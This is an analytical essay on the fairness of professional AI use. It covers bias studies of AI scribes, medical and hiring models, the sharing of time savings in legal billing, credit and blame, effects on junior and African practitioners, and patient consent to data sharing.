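The records of one consultation can show who let an error through, but not whether such errors keep harming the same kinds of people. The patient whose signed note listed the wrong blood thinner had an accent that her doctor's AI scribe transcribed badly. The practice would have to decide what it counts as unfair before it could check whether other patients with her accent run the same risk.

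### Three notions of fairness

Equal accuracy means that errors are equally common across groups of people. Equal treatment means that changing only a person's group does not change the output. Fair portrayal means that a document neither demeans people nor plays down what matters about them.

A tool can meet one of these standards and fail another. An AI scribe that ignores the race on a patient's file would pass a test of equal treatment that changes only that entry, but it might still mishear an accent that many patients of one race share. A summary can be true in every sentence but name a man's illnesses and refer to a woman's only as "health issues". A respectful, accurate letter can recommend a scan for a rich patient and none for a poor one with the same symptoms.

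Equal treatment has the most exact definition. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) uses a version that Kusner and colleagues called counterfactual fairness. A model is fair to a person in this sense if every possible output stays exactly as likely when her group changes and everything else about her stays the same. Kusner and colleagues had outputs such as insurance premiums in mind, but comparing probabilities also suits language models, which can answer the same request in different ways. Two different answers for a man and a woman are therefore weak evidence of bias, so testers have to repeat the request many times.

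The standard applies only where a person's group has no bearing on the right answer. It does not apply when a young woman has abdominal pain, for example, because a doctor should consider pregnancy. Rickman left out records that mentioned mastectomies or domestic violence because swapping the gender would not have produced a comparable case.

An unfair description of a person can lead to unfair treatment. Researchers distinguish representational harm, which lies in the description itself, from allocational harm, which lies in the treatment or services a person gets. If a social worker uses a summary to decide how much help an old woman needs, a summary that plays down her illness may leave her with too little care.

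### What an overall error rate hides

Suppose an AI scribe makes material errors in 2% of the notes of 900 patients and in 6% of the notes of another 100, whose accent it handles less well. That makes 18 errors in the larger group and 6 in the smaller, so a tenth of the patients suffer a quarter of the errors. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise an error rate of 2.4% (24 errors in 1,000 notes), although patients in the smaller group run three times the risk of the others.

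The overall error rate can improve even while the smaller group's rate gets worse. If an update cuts the larger group's rate to 1% and raises the smaller group's to 9%, each group has nine errors and the overall rate falls to 1.8%.

A buyer should therefore ask for the error rate in each group and the number of notes it is based on. Six errors in 100 notes are fairly strong evidence of a problem, because a tool with a true error rate of 2% would make six or more less than 2% of the time. A test with only 25 notes from the smaller group would probably find one or two errors, too few to tell a rate of 6% from one of 2%.

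### Accents, dialects and languages

An AI scribe usually transcribes the recording, and a language model then turns the transcript into a note. In the best-known test of the transcription step, from 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues gave recordings of 42 white and 73 Black Americans to speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got about 19% of the words wrong for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers of both races said identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to how the systems processed sound rather than to the speakers' word choice.

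Speech recognition has improved much since then, so those rates are out of date. But as the calculation above shows, the average can improve without the gap closing.

Dialect can cause errors even when the system recognizes every word. In African American English, "he be coughing" means that he coughs regularly. If a model changes this to "he is coughing", the note describes a lasting symptom as a passing one, and the sentence will look normal to a reader.

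Consultations in other languages, or with a relative interpreting, are even harder. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) lists non-English visits and visits with several speakers among the barriers to the fair use of scribes. A pilot can easily miss these patients. In the paper's own survey at a New York hospital, 95 of the 103 patients who answered spoke English as their first language.

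### Summaries that play down women's needs

Rickman's study is the clearest test of how language models portray people when working from real professional records. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in the care of a London council and used Meta's Llama 3, a language model, to make a copy of each with the gender swapped. He discarded pairs that differed in anything but gendered words. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were from 2024, and the other two from 2019.

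Gemma's summaries described men and women differently. Words for physical health appeared about 5% more often for men, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Of 19 uses of "disabled", 18 described men. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching summary for a woman mentioned "health complications". Rickman searched for invented diagnoses and found only 18 in all the summaries, so the difference came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

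Software that scores the tone of a text rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. Councils give care based on need, so a summary that makes a woman sound healthier and more capable could lead to her getting less care. A check for insulting language would not have found this problem.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference by gender on any measure. A council that knew to test for such differences could therefore have avoided the problem by choosing Llama 3 over Gemma.

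The study has limits. Both newer models are well over two years old, and the records came from one council and were at most 500 words long. Rickman also did not test whether social workers would allocate less care after reading the women's summaries. He thinks an in-person visit should correct some first impressions, but probably not all.

Models can also portray groups unfairly when they write from scratch. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study in which GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in recommendation letters for men, and more words for warmth in letters for women. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 overrepresented men among the patients it invented for 14 of 15 heart conditions, by 30%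 on average. A medical teacher who used such cases would train students to expect heart disease in men.

Later models did no better on a similar test. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* examined o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The two models misrepresented the racial mix of patients in 78% and 89% of medical conditions respectively, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

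### Medical advice and the patient's background

The largest test of whether AI treats patients equally is by Omar and colleagues. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with varying patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that one version of each case was a control with no stated background.

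The models sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than other patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as rich. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that these differences did not match what doctors would recommend, and that instructions to the model reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases.

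Several of these differences gave disadvantaged patients more care, whereas people usually fear neglect. But needless procedures carry risks, and a patient with a broken wrist may reasonably object to a psychiatric referral made because she is gay.

Tests published in 2026 gave more mixed results, partly because researchers counted differently. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put a sentence about a patient's race and sex in front of 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers changed. But the sentence also gave an age, which defaulted to 45 if the question did not open with one, so a question about a newborn could follow a description of a 45-year-old. The 20.3% also includes answers that would have changed if the researchers had simply repeated the same question.

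Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, changing only the patient's race and sex. They compared diagnostic accuracy between racial groups 216 times, found ten statistically significant differences, and concluded that the models were biased. At the usual 5% threshold, about 11 of 216 comparisons would be significant by chance even if the models were unbiased. Horiuchi and colleagues chose not to correct for this, to avoid missing real differences. Four of the ten differences disadvantaged Black patients, which justifies a larger test but does not establish bias.

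The most careful of the new tests concerns pain management, where human doctors have a poor record. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave written cases to 17 models in 24 configurations. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, combining four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them through a name such as Greg Baker. The models rated the patient's pain and decided whether to recommend opioids.

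Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when given an identical request twice. Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 18% of these pairs, and in 19% of pairs in which the patient's identity differed. The 19% figure would look like serious discrimination without the 18% figure for comparison.

None of their 1,386 comparisons between identities remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in pain ratings was too small to matter on a ten-point scale. The few differences that stood out within a single model favoured Black patients. The opioid result is less certain because the smaller of their two studies could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The models also chose from a short list of answers, so they could still describe patients unfairly in a free-text note.

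All of these experiments change only a label or a name in each case, so they cannot detect errors that arise because real patients speak differently or have less detailed earlier records. To find those errors, a practice has to check its own patients' notes.

### Recommendations about job applicants

Recruiters use generative AI to summarise and rank applications, and here too the results conflict. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying gender and race but keeping the same work history, education and skills. Five models, some as old as GPT-3.5, estimated a suitable salary, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

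Part of that gap came from the researchers' wording, which called men "decisive" and women "empathetic", as real references often do. When both versions used the same adjectives, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing an expert. The models' written comments described women as warmer, but largely echoed the adjectives the researchers had inserted.

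Other studies that Keita and colleagues review found bias in different directions. In one, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates once the prompt included realistic detail about the employer. Another found that models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. The direction of bias evidently depends on the model, the task and the wording, so a firm learns little about its own tool from a published test of another.

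### Why a human reviewer may not remove bias

The person who signs a document can miss unfairness that her employer may expect her to correct, because she sees one document at a time and an unfair document often looks sound. For example, "health complications" is a true description of delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. A social worker who reads that phrase in Mrs Smith's summary has no summary of an otherwise identical Mr Smith to compare it with, so she may not notice what was left out.

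Checking every patient's notes equally carefully does not close a gap in accuracy either. If doctors caught half of the scribe's errors in the earlier example, whoever the patient was, the error rates would fall to 1% and 3%, and the smaller group would still face three times the risk. To bring that group's rate down to 1%, the doctors would have to catch five in every six of its errors, so they would need to know which notes to read more closely. They are unlikely to learn this from their own work, because in 100 notes with the same mix of patients, a doctor would expect about two errors among 90 patients and less than one among the other ten.

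Reviewers can also adopt a tool's bias, which is a form of automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job. Each participant had four minutes to pick three of five men for interview. Two were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and included to disguise the study's purpose. Participants who did not pick him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

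For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose two white men 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when a simulated AI favoured white candidates about as strongly as real models had in an earlier test, and to 90% when it recommended only white candidates. Advice that favoured the other candidates lowered the figure to 25% and 9%. Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted towards them.

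These were online volunteers, few of them with much experience of hiring, and nobody got or lost a job as a result. A working recruiter might resist more, or might have even less time. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, and suggests that companies could use such tests in training. In the paper itself, the 13% was only a trend, and none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

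Someone has to compare many documents to see whether errors are more common for some groups. A clinic could count how often doctors correct AI drafts for different groups of patients, but that count would leave out the errors doctors miss. Checking a random sample of notes against the recordings would be slower but more reliable, if the sample included enough patients from the smaller groups.

### Whether unaided professionals do better

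Defenders of these tools reply that professionals are biased too, so the tools should be compared with unaided practice. Bias among professionals is well documented. In one study of American emergency departments that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women received an opioid, against 56% of men with similar pain scores. In another, half of the participating white medical students and junior doctors believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than the others did. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits, in which staff were 41% more likely to underestimate the urgency of Black men's cases than of white women's. In hiring, an experiment with more than 83,000 applications found that distinctively Black names lowered the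 chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

It is harder to say whether the tools do better than doctors. The models' even-handed ratings compare well with doctors' record on pain, but the doctors were treating real people in crowded departments and the models were reading tidy written cases. Omar and colleagues used doctors' judgment to show that the differences in the models' advice had no medical justification, but this does not tell us how far the doctors' own advice would have changed with the patient's background.

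The University of Washington experiment compared the same people's choices with and without AI. They chose evenly on their own, neutral advice made no significant difference, and biased advice made their choices less even. But field experiments have found that real employers discriminate, so these participants were probably fairer than the recruiters who use such tools. Neutral advice might help a recruiter who starts out biased, but this experiment could not test that.

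Even a good comparison has to be made separately for each group. The table below takes the scribe's figures from the earlier calculation and uses two hypothetical practices to show how doctors might have performed without the scribe.

| Notes with a material error | Larger group (900) | Smaller group (100) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | 2% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Unaided doctors, practice A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
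| Unaided doctors, practice B | 4% | 10% | 4.6% |

In both practices the scribe roughly halves the overall error rate, but in practice A it makes the smaller group worse off than before. Those patients can fairly complain that others benefited at their expense. The doctors there could keep writing those patients' notes themselves until the scribe improves.

In practice B the scribe helps both groups, even though the smaller group's risk goes from two and a half times the larger group's to three times. Giving up the scribe to narrow that ratio would hurt the smaller group, the patients this was meant to protect. They can still fairly demand that the manufacturer fix the remaining gap, but they have no reason to prefer the old notes.

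One doctor's prejudice affects her own patients, and colleagues may notice that her decisions differ from theirs. Young and Matthews warn that a model could bring the same bias to every encounter, leaving no differing decisions to reveal it. However, a model is easier to test for bias, because a doctor would recognise a repeated case. Young and Matthews gave 17 models the same patient eight times, changing only the name, and paid less than $15 to test the commercial ones. Each clinic would still have to test the exact version and settings it uses, because the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for the same white male patient ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the configuration.

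## Who gains and who pays when professionals use AI

A tool with no bias can still be unfair. Suppose a clinic's AI scribe transcribes every accent perfectly and saves each doctor an hour a day. The clinic could use that hour to give patients longer visits, let doctors go home on time, or book four more appointments per doctor. If it books more appointments, the owners earn more and each doctor has four more notes to check.

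Distributive fairness concerns how a practice spreads benefits, burdens and risks among the people it affects, while bias in outputs concerns how documents describe and treat people. The two overlap, because a patient whose notes contain more errors also faces more risk, but removing the bias would not determine who gets the time AI saves.

Two standards help in judging such cases. The tools should leave no group worse off than it would have been without them, and whoever gains from the tools should also bear the risk of their errors. Neither standard is enough alone, because the first allows the clinic's owners to keep nearly the whole gain as long as nobody else loses, and the second would permit a tool that never made mistakes but put half the staff out of work.

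### Whether clients share the savings

If AI cuts a ten-hour task to two hours, an American lawyer who charges by the hour may bill for only two. The ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the country's largest lawyers' organisation, applied this rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their own rules on the ABA's. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses AI to draft a pleading in 15 minutes can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the draft.

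State bars have taken the same position on hourly fees. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was approved on 31 October. According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, the association told lawyers not to charge for time that AI saved or for time they spent learning a new tool. California lawyers may pass on the cost of an AI tool used for a particular client, but the law firm Wilson Elser notes that they need the client's informed written consent to add a profit.

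The hourly rule gives the client the whole saving. At $400 an hour, the bill for the ten-hour task falls from $4,000 to $800. A busy firm loses nothing, because it can sell the other eight hours to someone else. A firm without enough work loses $3,200 by working faster, so it has a reason to avoid the tool or raise its rates. A flat fee can divide the saving. If the client and the firm agree on $2,400, the client pays $1,600 less than before and the firm earns $1,600 more than it would by billing for two hours.

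Because every fee must be reasonable, the ABA committee also thought it "may be unreasonable" to charge the same flat fee for a task that AI has made much quicker. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, objects that clients should expect a lawyer who has AI to use it, so the agreed price already takes it into account. Otherwise, a client who wanted a quick, good result could get one and then dispute the fee because the work was quick.

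Josten also accuses the committee of measuring value by time. On that logic, he argues, a lawyer who spent five times as long writing a will by hand would have a better claim to a large fee than one who produced the same will with good software. The ABA's rule weakens this example because it refers to the time "required", and a will does not require handwriting. If AI becomes the normal way to draft, lawyers who refuse to use it will likewise struggle to justify their extra hours.

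His argument about agreed prices has had more success. The Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which the state's Supreme Court approved, holds that charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is not unreasonable in itself. The bar reasons that time is only one of several factors in a reasonable fee, and that prompting and checking AI may take more skill than working without it. It expects competition to lower prices eventually, but does not think lawyers should have to give up the whole gain while clients still receive value. Lawyers must adequately explain the basis of the fee, which may take more effort when AI has greatly reduced the time they spend.

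This approach suits a company with its own legal department, which can compare firms and bargain. It is riskier for a couple who buy one will in their lives and cannot tell whether $4,000 is a fair price. They depend on the lawyer's explanation of the fee, which should include roughly how long the work will take.

Even well-informed clients had seen little of the savings from AI by 2025. Everlaw, a legal software company, and the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC) surveyed 657 people in corporate legal departments across 30 countries. Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms* reports that 59% had noticed no savings from their law firms' use of generative AI, and only 13% had seen fewer billable hours for tasks such as document review. According to the ACC, 59% also did not know whether their firms were using it on their work. Clients who do not know whether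 their firm uses AI can hardly ask for a lower bill. This is a good reason for the Alabama State Bar's advice that lawyers be open about AI to avoid inflating their fees, reported in Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

More recent reports suggest that companies are instead saving money by using AI themselves. According to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026), the software company Clio found that AI was raising law firms' billable hours, while Everlaw found that companies were using AI to spend less on outside lawyers. Individual clients cannot bring the work in-house like this.

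The form of the fee also affects how carefully the lawyer checks the AI's work. Under an hourly fee the client pays for the time spent checking, while under a flat fee that time reduces the firm's profit. A client who pays the same flat fee as before is no worse off if the work is equally careful, but is worse off if the firm saves money by skimping on checks. Under the second standard, a firm that keeps the saving should not also use its contract to limit its liability for AI errors. American lawyers generally cannot limit their liability this way unless the client has separate legal advice, but consultants and software companies often can.

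### Full blame and partial credit

A professional who uses AI may gain time and income but lose some of the recognition that used to come with good work. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that users can deserve full blame for bad AI output while earning little credit for good output. Their argument has three premises:

1. A person who brings about harm through recklessness or negligence deserves blame, even if she did not intend it.
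2. A person deserves credit for a good result only if she put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice to achieve it.
3. Someone can produce a good result with generative AI without much effort or talent, but using AI does not excuse carelessness.
4. So a user can deserve full blame for a bad result and little credit for a good one.

The first premise is the ordinary rule on negligence. The second is plausible if "talent" includes an expert's ability to see the answer at once. The third is true of the researchers' own example, a student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT, but only sometimes true of professionals. A tax adviser who rejects half of an AI draft, finds a missing ruling and rewrites the conclusion has put in both effort and talent.

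In *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher quotes the claim, from an article he co-authored, that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit". On the second premise, though, the bar stays where it was, and a user who does less falls short of it. A professional can therefore still earn credit by checking well, but other people may not see that she has earned it, because a draft she corrected looks the same as one that was right from the start.

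Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect many workers to move from producing text to supervising the systems that produce it. This would create "achievement gaps", in which useful work gets done but no person can claim it as an achievement. An employer who reorganises work like this takes the gain and leaves the reviewer with most of the risk, so the arrangement fails the second standard. In the worst case, the reviewer becomes a moral crumple zone. Employers who plant errors in drafts to test reviewers could also use the results to recognise the reviewers who catch the errors.

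Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested how the public assigns credit and blame in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), questioning 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin wrote the post without AI in some versions, a standard language model wrote it in others, and a model with extra training on Robin's earlier writing wrote it in the rest. The post turned out either helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

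Robin got less credit for the helpful post when using the standard model than when using no AI, by 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the comparison for Singapore. The personalised model restored much of the loss, earning Robin 14 to 18 points more than the standard model in every country except China, where the difference of 5 points was not statistically significant.

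The type of model made little difference to blame. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants' experience with and attitudes to AI. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for using none. The theory does not predict this increase, only that blame stays the same.

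Participants in all four countries gave Robin more blame than credit, which fits the asymmetry but does not establish it, since the researchers warn that the two scales may not be comparable. Robin also only skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment did not test how people would judge a professional who had checked it properly. The researchers concluded that using the personalised model earned about as much credit as writing unaided. However, credit was 4 to 7 points lower with the model in all three countries where they could compare the two, and a larger study might find a real difference.

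A later pair of British studies with 774 participants, *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, found a similar rise in credit for paintings. But if a law firm trains a model on a senior partner's briefs and a junior uses it, some of the credit for the result belongs to the partner.

### Colleagues' judgements of people who use AI

People can lose standing with their colleagues for using AI even when their work is good. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review the same code. Reviewers who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, though they rated the code about the same. The penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men, and men who did not use AI themselves were the harshest critics of women.

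A year after the company they studied launched its AI coding assistant, 41% of its engineers had tried it, but only 31% of the women had. Women may have avoided the tool because they expected the penalty, but the adoption figures alone cannot show why fewer of them tried it.

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) also found a penalty. Across four experiments with more than 4,400 people, participants rated employees who used AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other kinds of help. But the penalty did not depend on the employee's age, gender or occupation. These participants read short descriptions of employees in many jobs, whereas the engineers judged code in a field where most of their colleagues are men. Women may therefore face a larger penalty for using AI in some fields than in others, but researchers would have to repeat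 the engineering experiment in other fields to test this.

If the difference is real, requiring engineers to label AI-generated code hurts women more than men. A team could keep the label, so reviewers know what kinds of errors to look for, and hide the author's name until the review is finished.

### What junior staff stand to lose

Juniors in many professions learned by doing the routine work that AI now does, such as summarising cases or fixing small bugs. Many now check the tools' output instead. In the Delaware fee dispute with the misdescribed cases, for instance, the senior lawyer left a junior and a paralegal to check the citations. Checking is hard for juniors because they have not yet learned what a good answer looks like.

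A small experiment suggests that relying on AI slows this learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. The half who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered one short session, so it cannot show whether the gap lasts over years of practice.

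Data on hiring is more plentiful but harder to interpret. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

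Generative AI spread just as interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so the timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm's money troubles should affect its AI-exposed and unexposed jobs alike. The pattern also held when they excluded technology firms. But a firm short of money might cut junior software jobs before other junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and the comparison could not distinguish that from an effect of AI.

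Other evidence conflicts with this. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, lawyers and software developers, to official records of their pay and hours. They found no effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. But their records ended in 2024, and an average over all workers could hide a fall among new entrants. Both studies are also old given how quickly the tools change. The fall in junior employment looks real in the United States, and AI is a plausible cause of part of it, but neither study shows how large that part is.

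Individual firms have little reason to protect junior posts. Training a junior costs a firm money now, and she may leave for a competitor later, so each firm saves by training fewer people. The profession then runs short of people who can check AI output, and future clients bear the risk. Professional bodies could counter this by requiring trainees to do some supervised work without AI before they qualify.

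### Practitioners whom the tools serve badly

An AI subscription can cost a lawyer in Nairobi as much as a lawyer in New York but be worth much less to her. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. They found that most of the effort went into what they call release work, which means making a draft defensible before it goes to a client, and that drafting itself was rarely the hard part.

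The tools helped these workers. A financial consultant finished two-hour tasks in 30 to 40 minutes. A sales manager with dyslexia could write polished emails, which he then edited to sound like himself. Another participant contributed to a proposal in a field he knew little about, though a trainer in the electricity industry warned that people cannot check work outside their own expertise.

At a Kenyan law firm, the extra effort came from checking AI answers that could miss local law. A partner found the answers "really Americanised" even when the tool could search the internet. The tool missed a Kenyan case that changed how courts read a statute, because the case existed only as a scanned document. A librarian checked legislation with the official gazette and the government printer, and the partner told staff to treat AI output as a starting point and return to primary sources.

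Other businesses gave up on some tools. The head of an outdoor recreation company stopped paying for a voice tool after a month because it could not pronounce local names. When an IT company's founder cloned his own voice, the clone had a British or American accent.

Abdulhamid and colleagues did the interviews between July and October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Newer tools search better and handle more languages, so some of these failures have probably been fixed. But the cause they describe, a shortage of local material for the tools to use, would persist wherever court decisions remain in unsearchable scans. They interviewed only regular users and had no comparison group elsewhere, so their study cannot show how much more repair work Kenyans and Nigerians do than Americans.

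Suppose a memo takes two hours to write without AI and 35 minutes with it, including checks, and that replacing American law with Kenyan law adds another 45 minutes. The Kenyan lawyer still saves 40 minutes, so she has no complaint by the first standard. But a lawyer who doesn't have to replace the law saves 85 minutes. If the two compete for the same international clients and prices fall to match the faster lawyer's, the Kenyan lawyer could earn less than she did before AI. The companies that sell the tools could reduce this gap by working with courts and legal publishers to make local law searchable.

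### People who cannot afford a professional

Most people with legal problems never hire a lawyer. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Chatbots are cheap and answer at once, so these people could gain more from generative AI than anyone else. But they have no professional to catch its errors, and people representing themselves already account for much of the recorded use of invented cases in court.

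Access to a capable model does not guarantee a good answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what they should do. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than a control group who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or ignored a correct suggestion. Newer models than the 2024 ones tested may be better at asking for missing information, but the study shows why a model's test scores can overstate its value to someone using it on their own.

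The two standards lead to different conclusions in this case. Suppose 1,000 tenants have a good defence against eviction, and 300 would file it on time without help. With a chatbot, 600 file on time, but 50 of the original 300 miss the deadline because the chatbot gave them the wrong date. Tenants as a group are much better off, although 50 of them may lose their homes because of the tool. By the second standard, the chatbot's maker should bear some of that loss because it earns money from their use, but in practice the tenants bear nearly all of it.

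If the company had to pay for every error, it might refuse legal questions, and the 350 tenants who gained would lose that help. A narrower duty would work better. It could require the company to test its answers on deadlines and other points where a mistake could do serious harm, direct users to the court's own page on those points, and pay for errors only if it had not done these things.

Cheaper professional help would reduce the problem at its source. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* connects cheaper help to the dispute over flat fees. A flat fee tells a tenant the price in advance, and a lawyer who can keep part of the time AI saves has a reason to take small cases. Legal aid organisations, which do not charge most of their clients, could pass on the whole saving by helping more people. Melnitsky (2026), in *New Guidelines for Using AI To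 Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations*, reports that the New York State Bar Association adopted recommendations for this purpose in January. If AI halved the time a legal aid lawyer spent on each eviction case, she could help twice as many tenants and still check every deadline herself.

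## Consent of clients and patients to the use of their data

A legal aid lawyer who uses AI to prepare a tenant's eviction defence in half the time usually has to give the tool the tenant's lease, bank statements and perhaps a letter about her health. The tenant benefits from the faster work, but a company she has never dealt with may now hold copies of her papers. Whether the lawyer has wronged her depends on confidentiality, disclosure and informed consent. These are easy to confuse because professionals often cover all three in one sentence.

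### Confidentiality, disclosure and consent

Confidentiality concerns who receives the client's information. A lawyer breaches it if a tenant's bank statements reach someone who should not see them, even if the tenant never finds out. Disclosure concerns what the tenant knows about how her lawyer works. Informed consent is the voluntary agreement of a competent person who has been told, and has understood, what matters to the decision.

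A professional can meet one of these duties and fail another. If the lawyer runs a model on the office's own computers, no outsider receives the tenant's papers, but the tenant may still want to know that software drafted her defence. A line at the end of every letter saying that staff use AI discloses the practice, but the tenant has not agreed to it. If she does agree to one tool, her consent does not cover the lawyer later pasting the same papers into another.

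Lawrence and colleagues, who studied consent to AI scribes at New York University's hospital, list four core elements of consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation. A doctor who wants to use a scribe discloses enough if he tells the patient the facts that could change her answer, such as that an outside company will receive the recording. She understands if she could describe roughly what will happen to the recording. Her choice is voluntary if she can refuse without losing the appointment or the doctor's goodwill. She authorises the recording by giving permission in words or by an unmistakable gesture, not by staying silent.

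Authorisation is the easiest element of consent to write down, so a clinic can have a record of it while the other three are missing. In the case of the signed note, the patient nodded when her doctor mentioned a tool that helped him take notes. She may have authorised help with notes, but she cannot have authorised a recording he had not told her about.

### Where the data go

An AI scribe usually runs on the doctor's phone or computer and sends the audio to the vendor's servers. The vendor returns a draft note, which the doctor edits and adds to the patient's record. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on behalf of patients of two Californian health systems, describes this process for Abridge, a widely used scribe.

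The vendor may keep the audio and transcript after the note is finished. A patient of another Californian provider says his clinic told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. The product team told a doctor in the New York study that the data would be kept for up to a year and that the team would study transcripts to improve the tool, which made the doctor uncomfortable. Vendor staff may also listen to recordings to check quality or fix faults. Potter Handy alleges that Abridge's staff could do this and that the company might use recordings to improve its models, but makes these claims only "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff thinks they are true but cannot yet prove them.

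Whatever an accountant types into a chatbot goes to the company that runs it, and how the company may use it depends on the type of account. OpenAI, for example, may train its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default does not train on those from business accounts. Staff who use personal accounts because their firm has not approved a tool may therefore expose clients' data more than the firm realises.

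A court order can prevent professionals from keeping a promise to delete a client's data. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order stood until September and covered personal accounts but not those of large businesses. While it was in force, a consultant using a covered account could not have kept a promise to delete a client's data within a month.

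Patients do not always see how these steps depend on each other. In the New York survey, 77 of 103 patients were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, and 61 did not want the vendor to have their data. At least 35 therefore held both views, although the usual kind of scribe cannot work unless the vendor receives the audio. Some of them may have been thinking of the vendor selling their data or using it for training when they objected to sharing. A doctor who asks only "Is it all right if I use this?" will not find out which patients hold both views.

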